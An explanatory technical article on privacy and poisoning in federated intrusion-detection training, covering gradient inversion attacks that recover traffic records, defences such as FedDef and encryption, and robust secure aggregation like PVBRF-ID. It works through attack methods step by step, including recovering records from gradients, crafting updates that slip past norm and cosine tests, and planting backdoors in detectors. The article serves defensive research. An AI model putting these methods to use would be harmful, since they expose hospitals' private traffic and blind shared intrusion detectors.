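2. Each hospital runs the model on a batch of its own flow records, compares the outputs with the correct labels and computes a gradient, with one correction for every parameter.
3. Each hospital uploads its gradient and keeps its flow records.
4. The server averages the gradients, corrects the model and sends out the new version.

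If θ is the model's parameters, g_k the gradient from hospital k, p_k that hospital's weight in the average and η the learning rate, the new model is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_k p_k\, g_k$$

For example, if a parameter is 0.500 and the hospitals send gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the equally weighted average is 0.2. A learning rate of 0.1 then lowers the parameter to 0.480.

Researchers call this version FedSGD. In the more common FedAvg, each participant takes one or more training steps and uploads the changed parameters, which the server averages. If a participant takes only one step of plain gradient descent, the server can still calculate the gradient by subtracting the new parameters from the old ones and dividing by the learning rate. In both versions, the server receives each hospital's update before averaging it with the others.

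### Extracting a single record

A neuron in the model's first layer multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds the products together and then adds a bias b. Call the result z. The common ReLU neuron passes z on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = c\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i = \frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

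Anyone who has the gradient for one record can therefore recover its features by division, as long as at least one neuron has a nonzero bias gradient.

Engineers usually scale features to between 0 and 1 before training. For the employee's upload to the fertility clinic, suppose the largest values in the data are 300 seconds, 15 million bytes sent and 2 million bytes received, and that c is −0.05 at one neuron.

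| Feature | Original value | Scaled value | Weight gradient | Divided by bias gradient (−0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 184.2 seconds | 0.614 | −0.0307 | 0.614 |
| Bytes sent | 12,870,000 | 0.858 | −0.0429 | 0.858 |
| Bytes received | 268,000 | 0.134 | −0.0067 | 0.134 |

The server receives only the weight gradients and the bias gradient. If it has each feature's range, as Chen and colleagues assume, it can convert the last column back into seconds and bytes.

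A batch of several records is harder, because the gradient adds their contributions together. Division then returns a mixture:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b} = \frac{\sum_j c_j\, x_{j,i}}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where j runs over the records that activate the neuron. Suppose the batch also contains a colleague's visit to a news site, which lasted 6 seconds, sent 30,000 bytes and received 900,000. If c is −0.05 for this record too, the server recovers a connection of 95 seconds that sent 6.45 million bytes and received 584,000. That looks plausible, but nobody made such a connection. If c is instead +0.03 for the second record, the server gets a connection that received −680,000 bytes, which is impossible.

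Chen and colleagues prove that their version of the calculation, which combines all the neurons in the layer, works only for a batch of one. Larger batches can still leak records, because a neuron that responds to only one record in the batch reveals that record exactly, and later attacks exploit this.

### Matching the gradient

Another attack replaces division with a search. The attacker fills a dummy record and its label with random numbers, computes the gradient that they would produce and compares it with the gradient that the hospital sent. The attacker then adjusts the dummy to bring the two closer and repeats the comparison. If g is the hospital's gradient, the search looks for

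$$\min_{x^*,\,y^*}\ \left\| \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y^*) - g \right\|^2$$

If the dummy record's gradients closely match the shared ones, the dummy record often resembles the real one. To apply the attack to traffic, Chen and colleagues kept each feature within its legal range and rounded discrete features, such as the protocol, to whole numbers.

The search becomes harder as the batch grows, because there are more unknown values while the gradient stays the same size. Tables add to the difficulty because a search that moves in small steps cannot easily switch from one category to another, and a wrong row of numbers may look as plausible as the right one.

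*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) addressed both problems. The attack gives every category a continuous weight, so the search can shift gradually between categories. It runs the search many times from different starting points, lines up the recovered records and takes the median of each feature. If the runs agree on a value, the attacker has reason to trust it. The attack recovered between 70.8% and 84.9% of the data in batches of 32. In batches of 128, the attacker could still identify a quarter of the recovered data that was more than 90% accurate. The experiments covered four tabular datasets, none of which contained network traffic.

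### How recovered traffic helps an intruder

Chen and colleagues simulated ten participants who trained a small network of three fully connected layers. The attacker was an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it receives. It had access to the model, loss function, batch size, and the type and range of every feature. The researchers used the older KDD99 collection, traffic from the Mirai botnet, UNSW-NB15 and the denial-of-service part of CIC-IDS2017.

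Their privacy score measures how far a recovered record x* is from the real record x. If C is the set of continuous features, D the set of discrete ones and d the total number,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{d}\left(\sum_{i \in C} |x_i - x_i^*| + \text{number of features in } D \text{ recovered wrongly}\right)$$

A score of 0 means perfect recovery. The table gives the results for single records early in training.

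| Defence | What the participant does | Protection of single records |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the true gradient | Score close to 0, with every label recovered |
| Soteria | Alters the data's representation at one layer | Almost none |
| Gradient pruning | Sets the smallest 99% of gradient values to zero | Limited |
| InstaHide | Mixes records together and flips some signs | Limited |
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise to the gradient | Score of about 0.1 to 0.4 |
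| FedDef | Computes the gradient from substitute data | Score of about 0.6 to 0.7 |

FedDef scored 1.5 to 7 times as high as the next best defence, depending on the dataset and the attack. Gradients shrink as training proceeds, which makes the search less reliable. Late in training, the search scored 0.2 to 0.5 even without a defence, but extraction by division remained about as accurate as it was earlier in training.

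The researchers then tested whether the recovered records help an attacker evade detection. In one test, the attacker trained a generator on 100 recovered harmless records until it produced similar ones. The target was Kitsune, a detector that learns normal traffic and gives each new record an anomaly score. Records generated from traffic recovered despite the existing defences mostly scored below Kitsune's alarm threshold. With FedDef, the scores were 2 to 15 times the threshold, so none of the attacks succeeded. Batches of 5 and 10 records from KDD99 gave similar results.

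In another test, the attacker recovered 100 malicious records and altered them to look harmless. Without a defence, Kitsune caught only 4% of the records from the Mirai data after one such alteration. With FedDef, it caught all of them on every dataset, because the recovered records were already so distorted that small changes could not make them look normal.

Hiding the gradients in federated training protects both the detector and users' privacy, unlike adversarial training, which strengthened a detector but weakened privacy in the image experiments. Even a hospital that cares only about catching intruders therefore has a reason to stop its partners from reconstructing its traffic.

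The size of the security benefit is less certain. FedDef fully protected only Kitsune. Generated records still evaded the federated model on CIC-IDS2017. Under FedDef's recommended setting, that model caught between 57% and 91% of the altered malicious records, depending on the dataset and the attack. On KDD99 and UNSW-NB15, malicious records recovered without a defence scored below Kitsune's threshold even before they were altered. Since these records were close copies of real attacks, Kitsune was probably missing those attacks anyway.

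Chen and colleagues also generated features rather than usable network traffic, and Zaro's experiments showed that an intruder controls only some of a connection's features. The server already has a copy of the federated model, so it could look for ways to fool the model without anyone's records. Recovered traffic would help an attacker most when the attacker cannot inspect the detector or wants to imitate one hospital's normal activity. Comparing the attack with one that trains the same generator on public traffic would show how much of the advantage comes from the leak.

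### How FedDef changes the gradient

Before each training step, a participant using FedDef replaces the real record x and label y with a substitute record x′ and label y′. The substitute should lie far from the real record but produce nearly the same gradient. If g(x, y) is the gradient for a record and its label, the participant minimises

$$\max(0,\ \delta - \|x'-x\|) \;+\; |y'_{\min} - y'_{\text{true}}| \;+\; \alpha \max(0,\ \|g(x',y') - g(x,y)\| - \tau)$$

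The first term penalises a substitute that is closer to the real record than δ. The second gives the true class the lowest value in the substitute label, so an attacker who picks the highest value will choose the wrong class. The third penalises gradients that differ by more than τ. A larger α favours accuracy over privacy. The researchers recommend setting δ and α to 1 and τ to 0, and run the search for 40 steps.

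At that setting, the federated model's largest loss of accuracy was 2.6 percentage points, on the UNSW-NB15 dataset, and training took about a third longer. FedDef took 200 seconds in a test where encrypting the gradients with the Paillier scheme, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, took 30,421 seconds. However, FedDef gives a weaker kind of protection than encryption does.

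Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with batches of 1,000 records but leakage with batches of 1, 5 and 10, so the small loss of accuracy and the strong protection come from different configurations. The defense might reduce accuracy more with very small batches, and batches of 1,000 would leak less even without it.

### An attacker who knows the defence

None of the attacks in these experiments was designed to defeat FedDef, but *SVDefense* (2025) points out that an honest-but-curious server may have legitimate access to the defence that the participants use.

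Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the attack. Let ΔW and Δb be the differences between the real and substitute gradients for the first layer's weights and biases, and let M be an upper limit on the size of the bias gradient. Then

$$\|x'-x\| \ \ge\ \frac{2\left(\|\Delta W\| - \|\Delta b\|\right)}{2M + \|\Delta b\|}$$

FedDef is designed to make the real and substitute gradients match. If they match exactly, ΔW and Δb are both zero, and so is the guaranteed distance. For a single record, the extraction formula gives the same result for identical gradients, so the substitute record must be the real one as long as the bias gradient is not zero. FedDef can therefore protect a single record only by sending a different gradient, which its third term penalizes. In a larger batch, the gradients can match even when the records differ, because different sets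 of records can produce the same total gradient.

The proof also assumes that each scaled record, treated as a vector, has a length of at most 1. Scaling each feature to between 0 and 1 does not ensure this. The three features of the clinic upload already give a length of 1.06. A length above 1 weakens the bound if the bias gradients differ.

Even a valid bound would cover only the distance between the substitute and the real record. It would not limit what somebody could infer about one from the other. The privacy score has the same weakness. An attacker who ignored the gradient and guessed 0.5 for every continuous feature would never be wrong by more than 0.5. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 on such features would mean that the attack was misled, and an attacker who knows how it was misled may be able to correct for it. (Discrete features can raise the score further, since any mistake counts as 1.)

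FedDef's substitute labels give the true class the lowest value, so an attacker who recovers one could find the true class by choosing the lowest value instead of the highest. In a dataset with only two classes, the class with the highest value is usually wrong, so the attacker could choose the other one.

A more general attack would train a model to undo the defence. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did this with auxiliary data, recovering records from protected gradients and breaking existing defences on images and text. To use this approach against FedDef, a server would run the defence on its own traffic, record the resulting gradients and train a model to predict the original records from them. *SVDefense* notes that this method assumes access to data like the victim's. A server could use public datasets or its own organisation's connections, though these might not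 resemble a hospital's traffic closely enough. FedDef also starts each search from random values, which would make its effect harder to learn. Until somebody tests this attack, FedDef's results apply only to attackers who do not adapt to it.

### Larger batches and dishonest servers

Large batches provide some protection without any special defence. Attacks published in 2026 show how far that protection goes for tabular data.

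Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, start with neurons that respond to only one record. Suppose neuron A responds to both the clinic upload and the news visit, while neuron B responds only to the upload. The server recovers the upload exactly by division at B. It then tries each possible label until the model reproduces the gradient observed at B, and this match also confirms that the record is genuine. Next, the server calculates the upload's contribution at A and subtracts it, leaving only the news visit, which it can also recover by division. In a larger batch, each subtraction may isolate more records.

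They tested the attack on phone motion-sensor data, using an honest-but-curious server and a newly initialised network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Batch size | Share of records recovered | Approximate number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 64 |
| 128 | 47.5% | 61 |
| 256 | 11.5% | 29 |
| 1,024 | 2.0% | 20 |

A batch of about a thousand records, the size Chen and colleagues used in their accuracy tests, protects most of the records but not all. Chen and colleagues' detectors would probably leak less than this network, because their first layer has only twice as many neurons as features and each neuron can reveal at most one record.

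In the image experiments, the first records to leak were unusual ones, which activate neurons that few other records do. If traffic behaves similarly, a 13-megabyte upload in a batch of short web visits would be among the most exposed records. An average recovery rate would then understate the risk to users with unusual connections.

A server that tampers with the model can recover much more. In the attack described in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the server gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so each neuron responds only to records whose weighted sum of features exceeds its threshold. The server then subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons, which leaves only the contribution of records that fall between their thresholds. Over several rounds, it moves the thresholds until each interval contains one record. It uses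 an algebraic test to check when it has isolated a record, so it does not have to rely on whether the recovered values look plausible.

The attack took 11 rounds to recover all 2,048 census records that a participant held. The best earlier method, from *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), needed 20 rounds even when the researchers supplied the actual distance between records. With a poor estimate of that distance, about 8% of the earlier method's reconstructions were false, and the attacker could not tell which.

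*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that participants look for this kind of tampering by running statistical checks on the model's parameters before training. It concludes that malicious servers do not pose a serious threat to practical systems that use these checks. Diana and colleagues assume that participants trust the server and do not run such checks. The checks cannot detect a server that only reads the gradients and does not tamper with the model.

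*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) raises the broader objection that many demonstrations rely on simplified models or idealised training that differ from real deployments. The objection about models applies less to intrusion detection, where a small, fully connected network is a realistic choice. The two attacks from 2026 also require such a network. The objection about training still matters, because a single training step on a small batch is the easiest case to attack. However, participants train on the same records repeatedly, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate information over many rounds.

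There is little evidence from traffic data beyond FedDef. Chennoufi and colleagues tried to reconstruct data from the class summaries that PROTEAN participants share, and obtained at most a typical profile of each class. This is reassuring about the summaries, but participants also send model updates, and individual connections might still be recoverable from those. The two attacks from 2026 require a fully connected first layer, so they would not work on PROTEAN's convolutional model in their current form, but gradient matching has no such requirement.

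### Encrypting the updates

Participants could encrypt their updates so that the server can access only their total. This hides the individual gradients that the attacks need, without the loss of accuracy that noise can cause. The main obstacle is computing time, as the Paillier test showed.

Compression reduces the amount of data to encrypt. *EdgeDetect* (2026) describes a federated detector that turns each gradient value into +1 or −1 and then applies Paillier encryption. This cut communication by a factor of up to 32. The detector reached 98.0% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017, though high accuracy is easy to achieve on that dataset.

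Another option is to encrypt only part of the model. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) found that model inversion depends heavily on access to the first layers, while membership inference depends more on the last ones. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced membership leakage by a factor of 17.8, and training ran about four times faster than with full encryption. Encrypting a detector's first layer would hide the two gradients that an attacker divides to extract traffic, but the last layers might still reveal membership.

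Tests of encrypted detectors are weak evidence of how much traffic would leak without encryption. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports that the similarity between real and reconstructed records fell from 0.78 with plain averaging to 0.07 with encrypted updates. The similarity measure was designed for images, so its values are hard to interpret for flow records, and an attacker without the key should recover only noise anyway. Who holds the key matters more. This system relies on a trusted auditor to distribute the keys and inspect the updates, so participating hospitals would have to trust the auditor instead of the server. If nobody can inspect individual updates, a malicious participant can poison the detector more easily.

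## Checking for poisoned updates without reading them

In robust aggregation, a server compares all the updates and discards or outvotes the ones that look wrong, which can limit the damage from poisoned updates. The server must read each update to do this. Secure aggregation prevents that by using cryptography to let the server learn only the sum of the updates.

PVBRF-ID, a protocol for intrusion detectors published in October 2026, resolves part of this conflict. Two servers jointly test each update, and neither can read it.

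### Outvoting a malicious participant

A single participant can move an average by any amount. Suppose two honest hospitals send 0.2 and −0.1 for one parameter. A third hospital can make the average −1 by sending −3.1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant, meaning one who may send anything.

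Robust rules replace the average with something harder to move. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, describe the common ones:

- For a trimmed mean, the server sorts the values that participants sent for each parameter, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest. If k is at least the number of attackers, they cannot drag the result far. The median is the extreme case, which keeps only the middle.
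- Krum compares whole updates and picks the one with the closest neighbours. If there are n participants and at most f attackers, the score of update u_i is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_j - u_i\|^2$$

where N_i contains the n − f − 2 updates nearest to u_i. The server uses the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates and usually works better, although Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove that it is robust.

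With ten hospitals and three possible attackers, each Krum score covers five neighbours. With three hospitals and one attacker, it covers none, so the rule doesn't work for federations that small.

These rules all rely on honest updates resembling one another. FLTrust, proposed by Cao and colleagues, relies on a trusted reference instead. The server collects a small clean dataset, called the root set, and computes its own update from it. It then weights each participant's update by how closely its direction matches the reference, ignores updates that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the reference's length. On handwritten digits, with a root set of fewer than 100 examples, the error rate stayed at 4% even when 60% of participants colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust.

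As *PoCQ* (2026) notes, all of these methods require one party to see every update in a round.

### Hiding updates in a sum

The usual form of secure aggregation, which *DisAgg* (2026) traces to a 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, hides updates behind random masks that cancel out. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. In this example, hospitals A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 9.

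| Hospital | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +7 +4 | 11.2 |
| B | −0.1 | −7 +9 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.5 | −4 −9 | −12.5 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The server gets the correct total and can divide it by three to get the average. In practice, participants convert their updates to integers and draw masks from the whole range of a large modulus, so a masked value looks random. If hospital C had sent an update of −3.1, the server would receive only a different random-looking number and end up with a less accurate total.

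In principle, the servers could run Krum or a trimmed mean on encrypted values. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why this takes so much computation. Secure aggregation can add values efficiently, but robust rules sort and compare them. A sorting program normally takes different steps for different data, so an observer could learn something about the data from the steps. The encrypted version must therefore always do as much work as the worst case requires. It is still unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation at all, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026).

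Comparing updates with a fixed reference takes much less work than sorting them or measuring distances between participants' updates, because the servers can test each update on its own.

### How PVBRF-ID tests an update

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol designed for oilfield sites that train a detector together. Two organisations, for example the company's security centre and a contractor, each run one server. A round works as follows.

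1. The servers compute a reference update r from a small clean root set and the current model.
2. Each site computes its own update u and splits it into two shares. The first share is random, and the second is u minus the first. Each server receives one share, which reveals nothing by itself. This is secret sharing.
3. The site also posts a commitment to each share on a public bulletin board. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, so the site cannot change the share later.
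4. The servers jointly test the length and direction of the update. They learn one accept bit per site, which is 1 if the update passes both tests.
5. Each server adds up its shares from the accepted sites and publishes the total. The two totals together give the sum of the accepted updates, which the servers divide by the number of accepted sites.

An update passes if

$$\|u\| \le \kappa\,\|r\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\langle u, r\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|r\|} \ge \tau$$

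The first condition is the norm test, which limits how far one site can push the model. The second is the cosine test, in which 1 means the update points in the same direction as the reference and −1 means it points in the opposite direction. The recommended settings are κ = 3.5 and τ = −0.3. In six rounds without an attack, no honest update was more than 2.07 times as long as the reference. The negative τ admits updates that disagree mildly with the reference, which a site with unusual traffic may send.

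Anyone can audit a server by checking that its published total matches the shares of the accepted sites, because multiplying the commitments to those shares gives a commitment to their sum. Each site can also check that the server's list includes its own commitment. A server that drops an accepted site will therefore fail the audit. The audit does not show that the accept bits were correct.

### A two-dimensional example

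Suppose the model has only two parameters and the reference is r = (1, 0). The length of r is 1, so the norm limit is 3.5.

| Update | Value | Length | Cosine | Norm test | Cosine test | Accept bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.89 | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Sign-flipped | (−1.0, −0.5) | 1.12 | −0.89 | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| Oversized | (4.0, 2.0) | 4.47 | 0.89 | Fail | Pass | 0 |
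| Designed to pass | (−0.93, −3.19) | 3.32 | −0.28 | Pass | Pass | 1 |

The servers get these results without seeing the second column. Suppose the honest site sends the share (7.3, −2.1) to one server and (−6.3, 2.6) to the other. The servers multiply their shares by the reference and get 7.3 and −6.3, which add up to 1.0, the product of the update and the reference.

The length is harder to compute, because squaring a sum is not the same as adding squares. A trusted dealer therefore gives the servers shares of a random vector a and of its squared length. The servers reveal only e = u − a, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know a, and use

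$$\|u\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2\langle e, a\rangle + \|a\|^2$$

If a is (2, −3), then e is (−1, 3.5), and the three terms are 13.25, −25 and 13. Their sum is 1.25, the squared length of (1.0, 0.5). The servers hold the last two terms only as shares, so neither learns the result. A secure comparison then turns the shared results into the accept bit.

The protocol's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that an attacker who knows the tests can send an update that barely passes both. If seven sites send the honest update and three send this one, the average changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.42, −0.61), and the second parameter moves the wrong way. Secure clipping, an optional step, shortens every accepted update to at most the length of the reference. The average is then (0.54, 0.03), which is too small but no longer points the wrong way. In general, three attackers among ten accepted sites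 can shift the average by at most 3 × 3.5 / 10 = 1.05 times the reference's length in each round, or 0.3 times with clipping.

### Results on Edge-IIoTset

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated ten sites using about 223,000 flow records in 15 classes from Edge-IIoTset. They divided the classes unevenly across sites, so attacks made up 14% to 95% of a site's records, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. Joint training with plain averaging clearly improved detection, reaching a macro-F1 of 0.706, compared with 0.536 for detectors trained at one site. Training on all the data in one place reached 0.716.

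In the sign-flip attack, two of the ten sites sent their real update multiplied by −4. The adaptive attackers knew the reference and both limits, and sent harmful updates that barely passed.

| Aggregation | Server reads updates | No attack | Sign-flip, 20% of sites | Adaptive, 20% | Adaptive, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Yes | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Norm test only | No | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.398 | 0.039 |
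| Trimmed mean | Yes | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum | Yes | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| PVBRF-ID | No | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | No | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.641 |

PVBRF-ID did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack, and it withstood sign-flipping. The norm test alone did almost as well against sign-flipping, however, because multiplying an update by −4 makes it too long to pass. The adaptive attack is the better test of the protocol. The norm test alone did no better than plain averaging against that attack, so PVBRF-ID's advantage came from the cosine test.

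No version had all the best results. Against 30% adaptive attackers, the version with clipping scored 0.641 and the version without it scored 0.571, but clipping lowered the score by about 0.01 when nobody attacked. Plaintext multi-Krum did better than both against these attackers. That comparison somewhat favours multi-Krum, because the adaptive attackers designed their updates to pass PVBRF-ID's tests, not to defeat multi-Krum.

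Two simpler attacks did little damage to any method. Plain averaging's score fell by 0.033 when two sites gave their records wrong labels, and by 0.017 when they relabelled every attack as normal.

The scores in the table may not carry over to a real network. Aljumaily and colleagues used one of the curated files with the formatting flaw that Galal found, and their features include the length of each text field, which would differ between "0" and "0.0". Even a detector trained at a single site recognised essentially all the harmless traffic. The flaw would affect all the aggregation rules in the table, so their ranking may still hold. The researchers also chose κ and τ on the same data.

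### Where the reference comes from

Aljumaily and colleagues tried using the previous round's average as the reference, which requires no data and avoids the work of building a root set. They found that attackers could take control of it, a failure they call reference capture. Once a few harmful updates pass the test, they shift the average. The shifted average becomes the next reference, which fits the attackers' updates better and the honest ones worse. With 30% attackers, the servers ended up rejecting 97% of honest updates, and macro-F1 fell to 0.017, below the 0.046 that plain averaging scored with no test and the same share of attackers.

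A clean root set prevents this, but someone has to supply it. The experiment used a nearly ideal one, with 1,500 flow records that came from the same dataset as the sites' data and covered all 15 classes. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well only if the root set is not too different from the participants' data, and the same probably applies here.

The two main ways to get such records are to collect real labelled data on the server and to capture traffic on a testbed, as Aljumaily and colleagues suggest. *SpectralKrum* (2025) objects that collecting real data on the server undermines the privacy reason for federating. Testbed traffic usually differs from real traffic, and a testbed cannot include an attack that only one hospital has seen so far, which is what the other hospitals would most like to learn about.

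### Honest sites that look suspicious

A robust rule may mistake a hospital for an attacker if the hospital has an unusual network or has suffered an unusual attack, because its update will also be unusual. Multi-Krum kept seven of ten updates in every round of the Edge-IIoTset experiment, so even when nobody attacked, it rejected 30% of honest updates, and did so unevenly. Aljumaily and colleagues ranked the sites by how far their mix of classes differed from that of the root set.

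| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Acceptance, most typical third of sites | Acceptance, least typical third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% |
| PVBRF-ID, κ = 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| PVBRF-ID, κ = 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| PVBRF-ID, κ = 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

Loose limits solved the problem for PVBRF-ID, but they also restrict attackers less. Without clipping, raising τ from −0.3 to 0 improved macro-F1 against 30% adaptive attackers from 0.571 to 0.640. It also raised the share of honest updates rejected in clean runs from 0.9% to 16.5%, and that share reached about a third by the end of training.

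Rejection also reduces privacy. The accept bits are public, so with a tight norm limit anyone can see from repeated rejections that a site's traffic is unusual. At κ = 1.5, a site's number of acceptances had a correlation of −0.52 with how atypical the site was. At κ = 3.5, the correlation was close to zero.

Other researchers report the same difficulty. *FUSE* (2026) studies federated learning that deliberately gives more weight to participants for whom the model performs poorly. These participants have legitimate reasons to send large updates, so a norm test alone would confuse them with attackers. The method rejected between 0% and 9.7% of their honest updates, but it also needs a small trusted dataset. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that most tests use 20 to 100 artificial participants, while hospital federations are often small. If the robust rule weights hospitals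 by their number of records, an attacker's share of the data matters more than the number of attackers. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a related problem for rare attacks when participants add noise and the server takes a median.

### What the servers can still learn

To measure the privacy gain, Aljumaily and colleagues tried to infer each site's mix of traffic classes from its updates. The model's last layer has one bias per class, which training changes according to how often the class appears. The mix estimated from plaintext updates had a correlation of 0.81 with the real one. The site's most over-represented class was among the top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A server that reads updates can therefore infer which attacks each hospital is suffering without reconstructing any individual connection.

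The correlation from one server's shares was 0.00. Each share is random, so this result was expected and mainly confirms that the software works. Combining both servers' shares returned the correlation to 0.81, so the privacy depends entirely on the two operators not cooperating.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider servers run by independent operators hard to arrange in practice, and designed their protocol, *RoFL*, for a single server. Rathee, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *ELSA* that such arrangements already exist, for example in Firefox's telemetry and in the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications. Hospitals could ask a health authority and an outside company to run one of the two servers each. A contractor that depends on the other operator for its income would be a weaker choice.

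Both servers also see the total, which reveals more about each site as fewer sites contribute. If the servers accept only one site's update, the total is that update. Rathee and colleagues therefore require the servers to combine a minimum number of updates before revealing anything. PVBRF-ID's description includes no such minimum, although tight limits or a captured reference could leave very few sites in a round.

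### Backdoors pass both tests

A backdoor makes a detector ignore attacks that carry a particular mark and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. In the Edge-IIoTset experiment, malicious sites marked half of their attack records with unusual values in three rarely used features and labelled them as normal. After training, PVBRF-ID's detector classified 100% of marked attacks as harmless. Its macro-F1 was 0.693, so an operator would have seen little wrong.

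The attack works because the malicious site actually trains on its altered data, so its update has an ordinary length and points in much the same direction as the other sites' updates. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found the same pattern for FLTrust, which was among the best defences against manipulated updates but among the weaker ones against poisoned data.

Lycklama and colleagues found that, on image classifiers, a norm limit stopped attackers who wanted the model to misclassify a common kind of input, because honest participants hold many such inputs and keep correcting the error. The limit was much less effective for rare inputs, which honest participants seldom have. A model must be able to learn from rare examples, and an attacker can exploit that ability. This is a problem for intrusion detection because intruders can choose a rare pattern for the model to misclassify.

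Trimmed mean cut the backdoor's success rate to 5%. Multi-Krum stopped it completely in about half the runs and not at all in the others. PVBRF-ID with clipping, added noise and a limit on each value of the average reduced the rate to 15%, but macro-F1 in clean runs fell from 0.708 to 0.680. The noise was far too weak for a meaningful differential privacy guarantee (epsilon was 41), and Aljumaily and colleagues present it only as a rough defence against backdoors.

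### The parts that remain to be built

The PVBRF-ID software simulates the secure comparison that produces the accept bit, the proofs that every value lies within its permitted range, and the clipping. It also assumes that a trusted dealer supplies the random vectors, and its commitments use numbers too small to be secure. These gaps should not affect the accuracy results much, because the simulated parts return what the real ones are supposed to, but the overhead figures are estimates.

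Even so, the protocol sent about 19 times as much data as plain averaging, or roughly 27 times with an allowance for clipping. For the experiment's small model, which had 2,319 parameters, the lower figure comes to 1.72 MiB per round. That is negligible for a hospital's internet connection but might be noticeable on a remote oil well's satellite link. Larger models would need to send proportionally more data.

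The protocol also assumes that both servers follow the rules. A server that cheats during the tests could change an accept bit without making the two servers' records disagree, and the audit would not catch it.

### Earlier protocols

Several older protocols also check updates that the server cannot read, but most check less. In Prio (2017), each participant splits its data among several servers and adds a proof that the submission is well formed, such as that every answer to a yes-or-no question is 0 or 1. With five servers, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data openly. Lycklama and colleagues' RoFL uses one server and adds zero-knowledge proofs, which show that each update stays within a size limit without revealing anything else about it. Rathee and colleagues' ELSA enforces a length limit with two servers and runs up to 305 times faster than RoFL. If one of ELSA's servers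 cheats, the updates stay private but the result may be wrong.

None of these would have stopped the adaptive attackers above, because none tests the direction of an update. FLOD, a protocol from 2021, does test direction; as Aljumaily and colleagues describe it, two servers reduce each number in an update to one of two values and compare the result with an update from a root set. FLOD reveals only the weighted total, so it leaks less than PVBRF-ID, but a site cannot check whether the servers counted its update. The tests of FLOD used images and did not include an attacker who had adapted to the defence.

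Unlike FLOD, the scheme by Lesaignoux and colleagues lets a single server read every update. The server then publishes a proof that it applied a cosine test correctly, without revealing whom it excluded. This proof fills the gap in PVBRF-ID's audit, but the updates are not private from the server.

| Protocol | Servers | Can one server read an update? | What the protocol checks |
|---|---|---|---|
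| Prio | Several | No | Whether the submission is well formed |
| RoFL | One | No | Size |
| ELSA | Two | No | Length |
| FLOD | Two | No | Direction, in simplified form |
| PVBRF-ID | Two | No | Length and direction, and that accepted updates count |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | One | Yes | Direction, and that the server applied the test correctly |

### Detectors that use weaker signals

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) looks for poisoning in a signal that is easier to obtain, the training loss that each participant reports. The server gives less weight to any participant whose loss jumps suddenly or stays high without changing. In a test with handwritten digits and five participants, one of them malicious, accuracy was 0.84 with this defence and 0.41 without it. A single number per round reveals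 far less than an update does, so the method might work with secure aggregation, though the researchers leave that to future work.

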